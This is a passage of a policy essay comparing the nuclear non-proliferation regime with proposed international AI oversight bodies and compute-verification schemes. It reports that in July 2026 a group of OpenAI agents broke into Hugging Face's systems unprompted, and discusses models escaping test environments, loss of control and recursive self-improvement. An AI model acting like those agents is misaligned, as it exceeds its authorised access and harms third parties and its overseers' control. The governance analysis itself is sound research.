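Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in 1991, as the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme was becoming clear. The following year they agreed to supply only buyers that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and added controls on goods with both civil and military uses. This made it harder to stay outside the treaty, as Gruber's theory would predict. South Africa joined in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, although changes of government and better relations with their neighbours also gave all three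 less reason to want a bomb.

### American "123 agreements"

The United States can add its own conditions to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It requires buyers of American reactors and fuel to sign "123 agreements", named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. A buyer must accept inspections and limits on enrichment and reprocessing, and it needs American consent before it passes on what it bought. If the buyer tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the material and equipment back. Congress can block an agreement by passing a resolution against it, but it would usually need enough votes to override the president's veto.

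The strictest of these agreements is with the United Arab Emirates. In 2009 the country promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, a commitment that American officials call the "gold standard". It then bought its four reactors from South Korea. The United States still had some leverage, because the reactor design included American technology that South Korea could not export without permission. But the Emirates had also secured a right to renegotiate if the United States gave a neighbour better terms.

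### The exemption for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to seek civil nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal required the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception to its most important rule. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on tests. It kept the other eight reactors and its weapons outside inspection.

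In 2008 the United States persuaded the dozens of governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception to its export rules for India, whose 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Ireland, Austria and New Zealand were among the states that objected, and any of them could have blocked the exemption, but the group approved it on 6 September after intense American lobbying.

The United States gained mostly diplomatically. It removed an old grievance and drew closer to India, which it hoped would help counterbalance China. Most of the commercial gains went to other countries, because the exemption let every supplier trade with India. No American company has yet brought a reactor into service there under the deal, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

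The exemption also weakened Washington's case against other exceptions. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, another state with nuclear weapons outside the treaty, arguing that an older contract covered them. The group had approved the US exemption by consensus, and the same rule has let China block India from joining since 2016.

### Rival exporters

*Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* (Brennan, 2025) argues that the United States is losing its lead in nuclear exports, and with it the ability to steer rules on safety and proliferation. Brennan attributes the decline to weak demand at home, a shrinking industry and workforce, limited government support and slow procedures. Russian and Chinese state companies can offer finance and quicker decisions. Russia also takes back spent fuel, so the customer doesn't have to deal with the waste. A reactor ties buyer and seller together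 for decades, and Brennan writes that these relationships could last a century.

Brennan gives no market shares, so his account shows the direction of the change better than its size. He also reports that some governments would prefer American reactors even if Russian and Chinese ones are cheaper. The evidence for this is thin. In the footnoted draft, *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*, he says he learned it in conversation with people working on an American export programme.

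Competition from other suppliers can weaken the conditions the United States attaches to nuclear sales. In late 2025, American officials were considering whether to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to keep it from turning to China. That would give the Emirates grounds to reopen their own agreement with the United States. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect such cases to become more common. They argue that the factors behind past American success against proliferation are all declining, so the United States will make fewer deals and "pay more" for those it gets.

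IAEA inspections can still happen when the United States loses a nuclear sale to Russia or China. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to insist on IAEA safeguards when they sell to a member without nuclear weapons. But the United States loses its own right to refuse consent for enrichment or to cut off the fuel. The regime can therefore outlast American dominance of the market while giving the United States less influence over other states.

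### Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme. Verdier reports that it employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from inspectors for nearly a decade. After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up the programme. Inspectors found and dismantled it with powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides. Those powers depended on military defeat, economic sanctions and agreement among the five permanent members.

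By 2003 the same members disagreed about Iraq. IAEA inspectors had returned and reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme. The United States could not persuade the agency to find otherwise or the Security Council to authorise an attack. It invaded anyway and found no active weapons programme. The episode showed that the United States had limited authority inside both bodies and that they had limited power to restrain it. Campbell Craig writes in the roundtable that non-proliferation had given supporters of the war a respectable justification.

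### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal for talks with Washington. In 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

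The agreement held back North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, but it collapsed after American officials accused the country of secretly pursuing enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and has since made them much stricter, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

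The agency had done its job by detecting North Korea's false declaration, but the United States could not make the country comply. It sold North Korea almost nothing, so it had little trade to cut off, and an attack might have led North Korea to shell Seoul, which is within range of its artillery. China, North Korea's main trading partner, did not want the government there to collapse.

### Iran

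In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection. The terms were meant to keep it at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. From 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than ten times the agency's "significant quantity", and the uranium would need little further enrichment to be suitable for weapons.

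On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board voted that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, after Iran failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. An operation on this scale takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. The Board had asked Iran to comply and had not authorised force.

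Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, but that "bombs are still falling". He adds that inspectors could measure enrichment but not determine whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, a question on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. He thinks the 2015 agreement might have prevented the crisis if it had still been in force.

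The strikes badly damaged the plants, but the agency lost track of the enriched uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors in July 2025. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 agreement to restore UN sanctions without a new vote that Russia or China could veto. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. The United States and Iran went to war in 2026. Inspections had almost stopped by November, when Grossi said the agency could not meet its duties in Iran.

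Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while Iran belongs to the treaty, so Grossi's statement implies that Iran had not left. Leaving would take three months' notice. Other governments may notice that Iran has been attacked while still a member, whereas North Korea has not been attacked since it left. That comparison leaves out Seoul's exposure to North Korean retaliation and the Board's finding against Iran, but it could still make the treaty look like poor protection.

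### Agency, supply, alliances and force

Most of the influence the regime gave the United States over other states came from alliances and nuclear supply. South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden depended on American protection, American fuel or both, and each gave up pursuing nuclear weapons. India, which had what it needed by 1974, did not give up its pursuit. Verdier's figures for defence guarantees and Miller's for dependent states support this, although the effects of protection and pressure are hard to separate.

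The years from 1978 to 1991 offer a rough test of what the agency could do when the suppliers were divided. It kept inspecting throughout, but Iraq built a programme that its inspectors missed, and Pakistan bought much of what it needed abroad. Inspections were also weaker then, so the suppliers' divisions may not fully explain these failures. Within a few years of 1991, the suppliers tightened their rules, the agency gained new powers and the Soviet Union collapsed. Nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed to the rise in ratifications that followed.

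Military force removed or damaged nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran, but it did not make either government follow American rules for long. In Iran, it also ended the inspections that would have shown what remained of the programme.

The IAEA itself contributed less, but the United States could not easily have done the agency's work alone. A government that would never have admitted American inspectors could accept international ones without seeming to submit to Washington, and other states were more willing to believe their findings. This made the demands of allies and suppliers easier to justify and obey. The agency added little where the United States had nothing to offer or withhold, as in North Korea.

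## Which oversight bodies have been proposed for AI, and who would control them?

IAEA inspections mattered most where a supplier or an ally could punish a state that broke the rules. Since 2023, companies and scholars have proposed several oversight bodies for AI. Most of the proposals include such a punishment, usually the loss of access to chips or models, but few include voting rules.

### From an inspecting authority to a US-led forum

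In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They proposed an international authority to oversee every project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. Less capable models would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

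The statement gave no country a special role. It also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project for them to join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement.

Later, in July 2024, Altman called for a US-led coalition to ensure that "democratic AI" would defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, 2024). He still used the nuclear comparison in February 2026, when he said at the AI Impact Summit in India that the world might need something like the IAEA that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

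On 13 May 2026 Chris Lehane proposed an AI oversight body that the United States would lead and that would include China as a member. He told reporters that one way to build it would be to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, with the AI safety institutes that other governments were setting up. OpenAI had already suggested this in Washington, although White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI, as Claims Journal noted.

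Five weeks later Lehane described a different membership. On 17 June the heads of several leading developers had lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries and their guests at Evian in France. Afterwards Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries", whose standards might secure continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Access was a concern because the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models only days before. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 financial crisis. It has no legal power over its members, who apply its recommendations through their own regulators.

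Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked at the same lunch for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes him and recommends changing the companies' offer so that governments and civil society help write the standards and someone enforces them. The paper's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to set rules against money laundering. The task force has no police, but countries on its blacklist soon have trouble dealing with foreign banks.

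In his *Financial Times* article of 1 July, Altman wrote that the forum would establish standards, provide expert analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE reports that government representatives and independent technical experts would sit on the forum, which would also help to govern AI companies. Altman wrote that the most important decisions should not rest with "a small number of companies in San Francisco" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He did not specify how the forum would enforce its standards. He also left unclear whether China could join, which would depend on whether the forum was open to anyone who follows the rules or only to democracies.

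Two weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described how state laws might lead to a US-led international framework. In the first stage, which he calls "reverse federalism", American states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard. California, New York and Illinois had already started. Lehane says the laws should require developers to publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Congress would then pass a federal law, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models, because states lack the expertise and the access to classified systems. The international framework would build on the federal law.

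Lehane explains the American stages at length but gives the international one a single paragraph, with no membership rules, votes or penalties. The plan is therefore mostly about national authority over domestic companies. In 2023, OpenAI wanted an international authority that would inspect developers and restrict their models, much as a stronger IAEA might. The 2026 forum would instead attract members by offering access to American technology, which makes it closer to the bilateral agreements of Atoms for Peace.

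### Chips as the price of membership

The UN secretary-general and the Pope supported an IAEA for AI in 2023, but Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that nobody had worked out a detailed design. He proposes two institutions, as in the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states that failed the checks.

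The agency would build on national rules. Governments would require developers to report any planned training run above a threshold, set in 2024 at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and eventually to get approval for it. The agency would turn these national rules into common standards and then monitor them in stages:

1. Its staff would compare what companies had promised with what they had published and with the findings of independent auditors.
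2. They would check remotely how developers were using their chips, with cryptographic methods that do not reveal the content of the work.
3. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

Belfield expects the last stage to take a long time. The IAEA did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened.

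Belfield would build the agency from the existing network of AI safety institutes, as Lehane proposed two years later, but he expected different members. He thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Each chip would have a unique identity number in a shared register. Reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start the register. If a chip went missing, auditors would hold the last registered owner responsible. Later chips might need a regularly renewed electronic permit to keep working at full speed.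 A state that returned to compliance could buy chips again. Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so no government could stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

Belfield compares his proposed agreement to Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is closer to the stricter rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992, because suppliers would first judge the buyer's whole system of AI regulation. In another respect it is more generous than the treaty, because any state that passed the checks could train frontier models, with no permanent class of permitted states. He still expects complaints about unfairness, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent the limits.

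In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a single agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier models at home, share the benefits of safe ones and keep dangerous ones away from non-members. The benefits might be cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training or cash. States that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and the poorer states that receive the help would have a large say in what form it takes.

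Members would negotiate the safety standards, and a central organisation would publish them. They would apply only to models that could contribute to a global catastrophe. O'Keefe proposes that each government then write them into its own law, because he doubts that states would let an international regulator govern their AI companies directly.

Suppose a member's regulator let a developer release a model that had failed its safety tests. Experts from the central organisation might discover this in an inspection, or other members might find it when they reviewed the country's record. Powerful members could also learn of it through their intelligence services and apply diplomatic pressure. If the government still did nothing, the other members could expel the country and cut off its supply of chips and software.

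O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. The United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain when he wrote, so they could begin without China. But he concedes that the agreement would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. He also thinks that a state that trains its own military models, or depends on a national champion to do so, may not regulate them as strictly as it would an ordinary company's.

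Both designs assume that training frontier models will continue to require enormous numbers of scarce chips. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to do it with fewer.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modeled on the oversight of aviation, shipping and finance. The organization would set minimum standards for how a country oversees AI, then examine the country's laws and regulators and decide whether to certify the country as a whole. It would not license companies or inspect individual models. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how well a government supervises its airlines, but leaves the supervision itself to that government.

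Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade, by refusing to import goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries. A carmaker in an uncertified country that used AI to design its cars could lose most of its export markets, even if the cars were safe. Certified countries could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified ones. The organisation might make both bans a condition of certification, so that no member could profit by trading with countries the others had shut out.

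Belfield sees the difference between this design and his own as one of degree, since his agency would inspect companies and data centres but also rely on national regulators. The difference matters more for the authority countries would have over other states, because a ban on chip exports gives power to the few countries that make chips and the machines that produce them, while a ban on imports gives it to any country with a large market. The European Union, which trains few frontier models, would have more influence in an organisation that relied on import bans than in one that depended on chips.

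However, the import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can test a toy for lead, but they cannot tell whether an AI model helped to design it. They would probably have to rely on paperwork from the exporter or ban whole categories of goods.

### Promotion and control in one body

The IAEA's Statute gives it a dual mandate to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, consider what AI governance could learn from this mandate. Belfield adopts it almost word for word for his proposed agency, and O'Keefe's shared benefits serve the same purpose.

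A country with no frontier AI developers has little to gain from inspections of other countries' data centres, but it might join an oversight body to get cheap models or computing capacity. The IAEA's technical cooperation has a similar appeal.

The help could spread the abilities that the controls are meant to contain. Law and Ho cite studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow that link civil nuclear aid to weapons programmes, and India's use of CIRUS is an example. O'Keefe similarly fears that a member might collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement with them.

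How easily help can be withdrawn depends on its form. If a country uses a model on an American company's servers, the company can quickly cut off access. It cannot take back a copy of the weights, and it would struggle to recover chips already installed abroad. But a government that wants to depend less on the United States will prefer the chips and the weights, so the benefits that would do most to attract members are also the riskiest to share.

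A body that both promotes and regulates an industry may also be too lenient with it. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency had both roles for nuclear power.

### Pacing and containment

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator of aircraft, as a model for domestic law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that independent testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed or have it withdrawn. Amodei allows that AI may one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter measures might then be necessary.

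For the rest of the world, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI and renounce AI-powered repression. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would need no international regulator. It would admit other countries once they met its standards. With its mutual defence and political conditions, it looks more like an alliance than like the IAEA.

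In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident, along with AI's growing ability to build its own successors, as a reason to slow down. He set out three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same continuing access that its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
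2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because some of the coordination would be legally difficult, presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Because legislation is slow, Amodei wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would add speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better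 AI systems without human help.

The third step asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. This is harder to accept than Belfield's proposal, under which a state that passed the checks could buy chips. By the terms of Amodei's June essay, a Chinese government that accepted every safety rule would still have to satisfy the coalition on repression before it could get chips. It might cooperate on safety without that reward if it feared the same accidents as the United States.

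Scientists made a narrower proposal. On 13 October 2026, about 400 of them from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models capable of cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The scientists wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The body would set the containment standards, keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make the registry public. The leading American companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

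The proposed registry would need less agreement between states than the other bodies. Governments that disagree about who should have advanced AI may still want to know when someone else's model has escaped its test environment. But the registry would rely on companies to admit their failures, and the leading state would have the most failures to report simply because it has the most frontier developers.

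### The designs compared

Dashes mark points that the published accounts leave open.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who votes | What is checked | What members receive | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, for comparison | Board of Governors | 35 Board members, one vote each | Civil nuclear material | Technical help | Loss of help, report to the UN Security Council |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An international authority | – | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | – | Limits on deployment |
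| Altman's forum, 2026 | A US-led forum of governments and experts | – | Capabilities and risks of models | Access to the technology | No access |
| Belfield | The agency, building on national rules | – | Developers, chips and data centres | Advanced chips, help with using AI | No advanced chips until they comply |
| O'Keefe | Member states, by negotiation | – | National regulation and how well it works | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | Expulsion, loss of chips and software |
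| Trager and co-authors | The certifying organisation | Member states | Each country's laws and regulators | Access to other members' markets | Import bans, possibly chip bans |
| Amodei's coalition | Each government, in coordination | Nobody, since each state decides for itself | Frontier models, under national law | Chips, chipmaking equipment, joint defence | Unsafe models blocked at home; adversaries denied chips |
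| Scientists' letter | An international body | – | Containment of cyber-capable models | An incident registry | – |

### The leading state's position

Altman and Hassabis both ask for a US-led body, but leadership could mean anything from providing the chair to holding a veto. In either case, the United States would certainly control the supply of the most capable models, which come mostly from American companies. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from them. A forum that rewarded its members with access to these models would therefore depend on US consent, even if every member had one vote.

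Belfield's and O'Keefe's designs also favour suppliers, but they give the privilege to more countries. The United States would share it with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make the chips or the equipment and materials for them. The same rules would formally bind all five, but the penalty could hardly be enforced against the United States, because Taiwan would have to withhold American-designed chips from the country it relies on for its defence. O'Keefe partly anticipates this by suggesting procedures to restrain powerful members that want to act alone. Under his design, the leading state would also contribute the most money, since the countries that profit most from AI would pay for the shared benefits.

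Amodei's proposed coalition would leave its members legally equal and sovereign. The United States would still have the strongest position, because most of the leading developers are based there and the other members would be joining its export controls. No outside body could overrule the United States, so it would give up very little.

Trager and his co-authors come closest to treating the leading state like any other member. The United States would need a certificate and might not get one soon, since Amodei was still proposing principles for a federal law on frontier models in November 2026 and the White House accord relied on promises. If the organisation refused to certify it, other countries would have grounds to restrict American goods made with AI. The size of the American market might deter them, but unlike a ban on chips, they could impose this penalty without controlling the technology.

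The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 and the body the scientists proposed would also apply the same rules to everyone. American companies would still have to do most of the work, because they run most of the projects the rules would cover.

If an AI body copied the IAEA's rule of reserving Board seats for the most advanced states, the United States and China would both have permanent seats. Lehane's May 2026 proposal is the only one from an American company that would include both countries in a US-led body, and he did not say how much weight China's vote would have.

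## Does AI resemble nuclear technology closely enough?

Most of the proposed AI oversight bodies borrow inspections or supply controls from the nuclear regime, but AI only partly shares the features that let governments control nuclear technology. Bombs need a scarce material, nuclear work leaves traces, suppliers had something buyers wanted, the main powers feared the same danger, and states owned the early industry.

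Two articles reject the comparison. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that AI is software, which spreads too easily to contain, and that nobody has shown it to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. They also point out that even one outdated nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It is therefore much harder for a treaty to define which AI models a state should not have than to forbid nuclear weapons.

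### A scarce physical input

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas a finished AI model is a file that people can copy. Belfield responds that making a frontier model is a physical process because it requires expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. He compares a training run to centrifuge enrichment, which outsiders can monitor as it happens.

He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists the main companies: Nvidia, which designs the vast majority of AI chips; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors; and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines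 that print those processors' finest circuits. A few buyers also account for much of the demand. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Chips are also harder to track than uranium. They are portable, they have many civilian uses, and factories make millions of them a year, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

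Horowitz and Kahn make nuclear scarcity sound more natural than it was. They write of finite raw materials concentrated in a few places, but many countries could mine or buy uranium. Most of them lacked a plant to enrich it or to separate plutonium, and India, Pakistan and Iran eventually built their own. Chips are likewise scarce because most countries lack the plants to make them, and that scarcity could end if more countries build their own.

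### Activity that inspectors can detect

Nuclear materials give off radiation and leave particles that inspectors can detect years later. Chips leave no such trace, but a large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and enormous power supply. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*), close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Belfield extrapolated in 2024 that a single training run would need 5,000 megawatts by 2030.

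Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They estimate how easily governments could find data centres of different sizes:

| Chips in one place | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy, from the building, its power use and public reports |
| 10,000 | Probably still fairly easy |
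| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Possibly quite difficult |

Nobody has tested these estimates against a government that was trying to hide its chips. For the smaller sites, investigators would need sales records and interviews with technicians and whistleblowers, but a government could easily withhold the records and silence the witnesses on its own territory.

Finding a data centre also tells inspectors less than finding an enrichment plant. Uranium that goes into a bomb has to leave the civil stock, so a shortage appears in the accounts. But a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, and an annual count would find nothing missing. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

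### Which inspection methods transfer

Some critics reject the IAEA as a model because they think it has failed. Belfield answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and checking for breaches. Afina and Lewis, who oppose the comparison with AI, agree that its safeguards have been extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. In 2023 they could still count Iran as a success so far. Inspections there have since almost stopped because of a political and military conflict, not a fault in the inspectors' methods. Those methods may be worth borrowing even if nobody copies the agency.

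Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of them. For each one she considered how complex the technology would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

- **A database of public sources.** The IAEA's software collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check what it finds. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or company.
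- **Voluntary reports.** States can tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add incidents and test results. She rates this as moderately feasible, since it depends on the companies' consent.
- **Inventories.** A nuclear plant must list all its nuclear material. The operator of a data centre could submit a confidential list of its chips, memory and networking equipment. She rates this as having low feasibility.

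Krawec gives the low rating because no organisation has the power to demand the list, not because chips are hard to count. That is a good reason to expect no such list soon, but we can infer little from it about what an oversight body with that power could do. Researchers could start the database now, but it would not reveal a training run that a government had kept secret.

Scher and colleagues describe the inspections that would be possible if states did grant such powers. The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement, and either could veto its decisions. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Monitors at chip factories would add new chips to the register. Sixteen H100s cost about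 $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some jobs to check whether the results matched. They could also limit what the chips could do. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

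Chips may eventually be able to report on their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that do this securely enough to resist covert tampering by a government. Until then, monitoring chip use would require people on site.

The agreement sorts training runs by the number of calculations they involve. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take at half their maximum speed.

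| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exceptions | More than 2 years |

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or 20 times the limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit is this low because the agreement is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence. A body that only checked compliance with safety standards could set a much higher threshold and would have far fewer places to inspect.

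According to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers verification practically impossible because developers keep advanced work secret and the technology spreads so fast. Baker, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Kozyulin seems right about finished models, but his claim seems too broad for large data centres.

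### What escapes the count

An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original stays in place. Nor can an inventory account for weights that have been published. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models. Their proposed agreement would forbid training them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, but changes below that limit could still remove a model's protections or adapt it to a harmful task.

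Small training runs also escape oversight. Someone with several clusters just under the limit could try to spread one large run across them. The agreement prohibits this and bans research that would make it easier, but governments would find these clusters the hardest to locate.

Algorithmic progress causes a slower and more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 chips to train a certain model in a few months. If the trend continued, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 3,300 chips a year later, 370 after three years and 14 after six, which is below the limit of 16. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary calculations by a factor of about seven.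 Nuclear inspectors have a much more stable task because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change.

Inspectors who only counted training runs would also miss what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That position has become harder to defend. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the work on building its next models, under human supervision, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to estimate it. But if models can do this kind of research, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do, which is more intrusive than checking whether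 a training run is under way.

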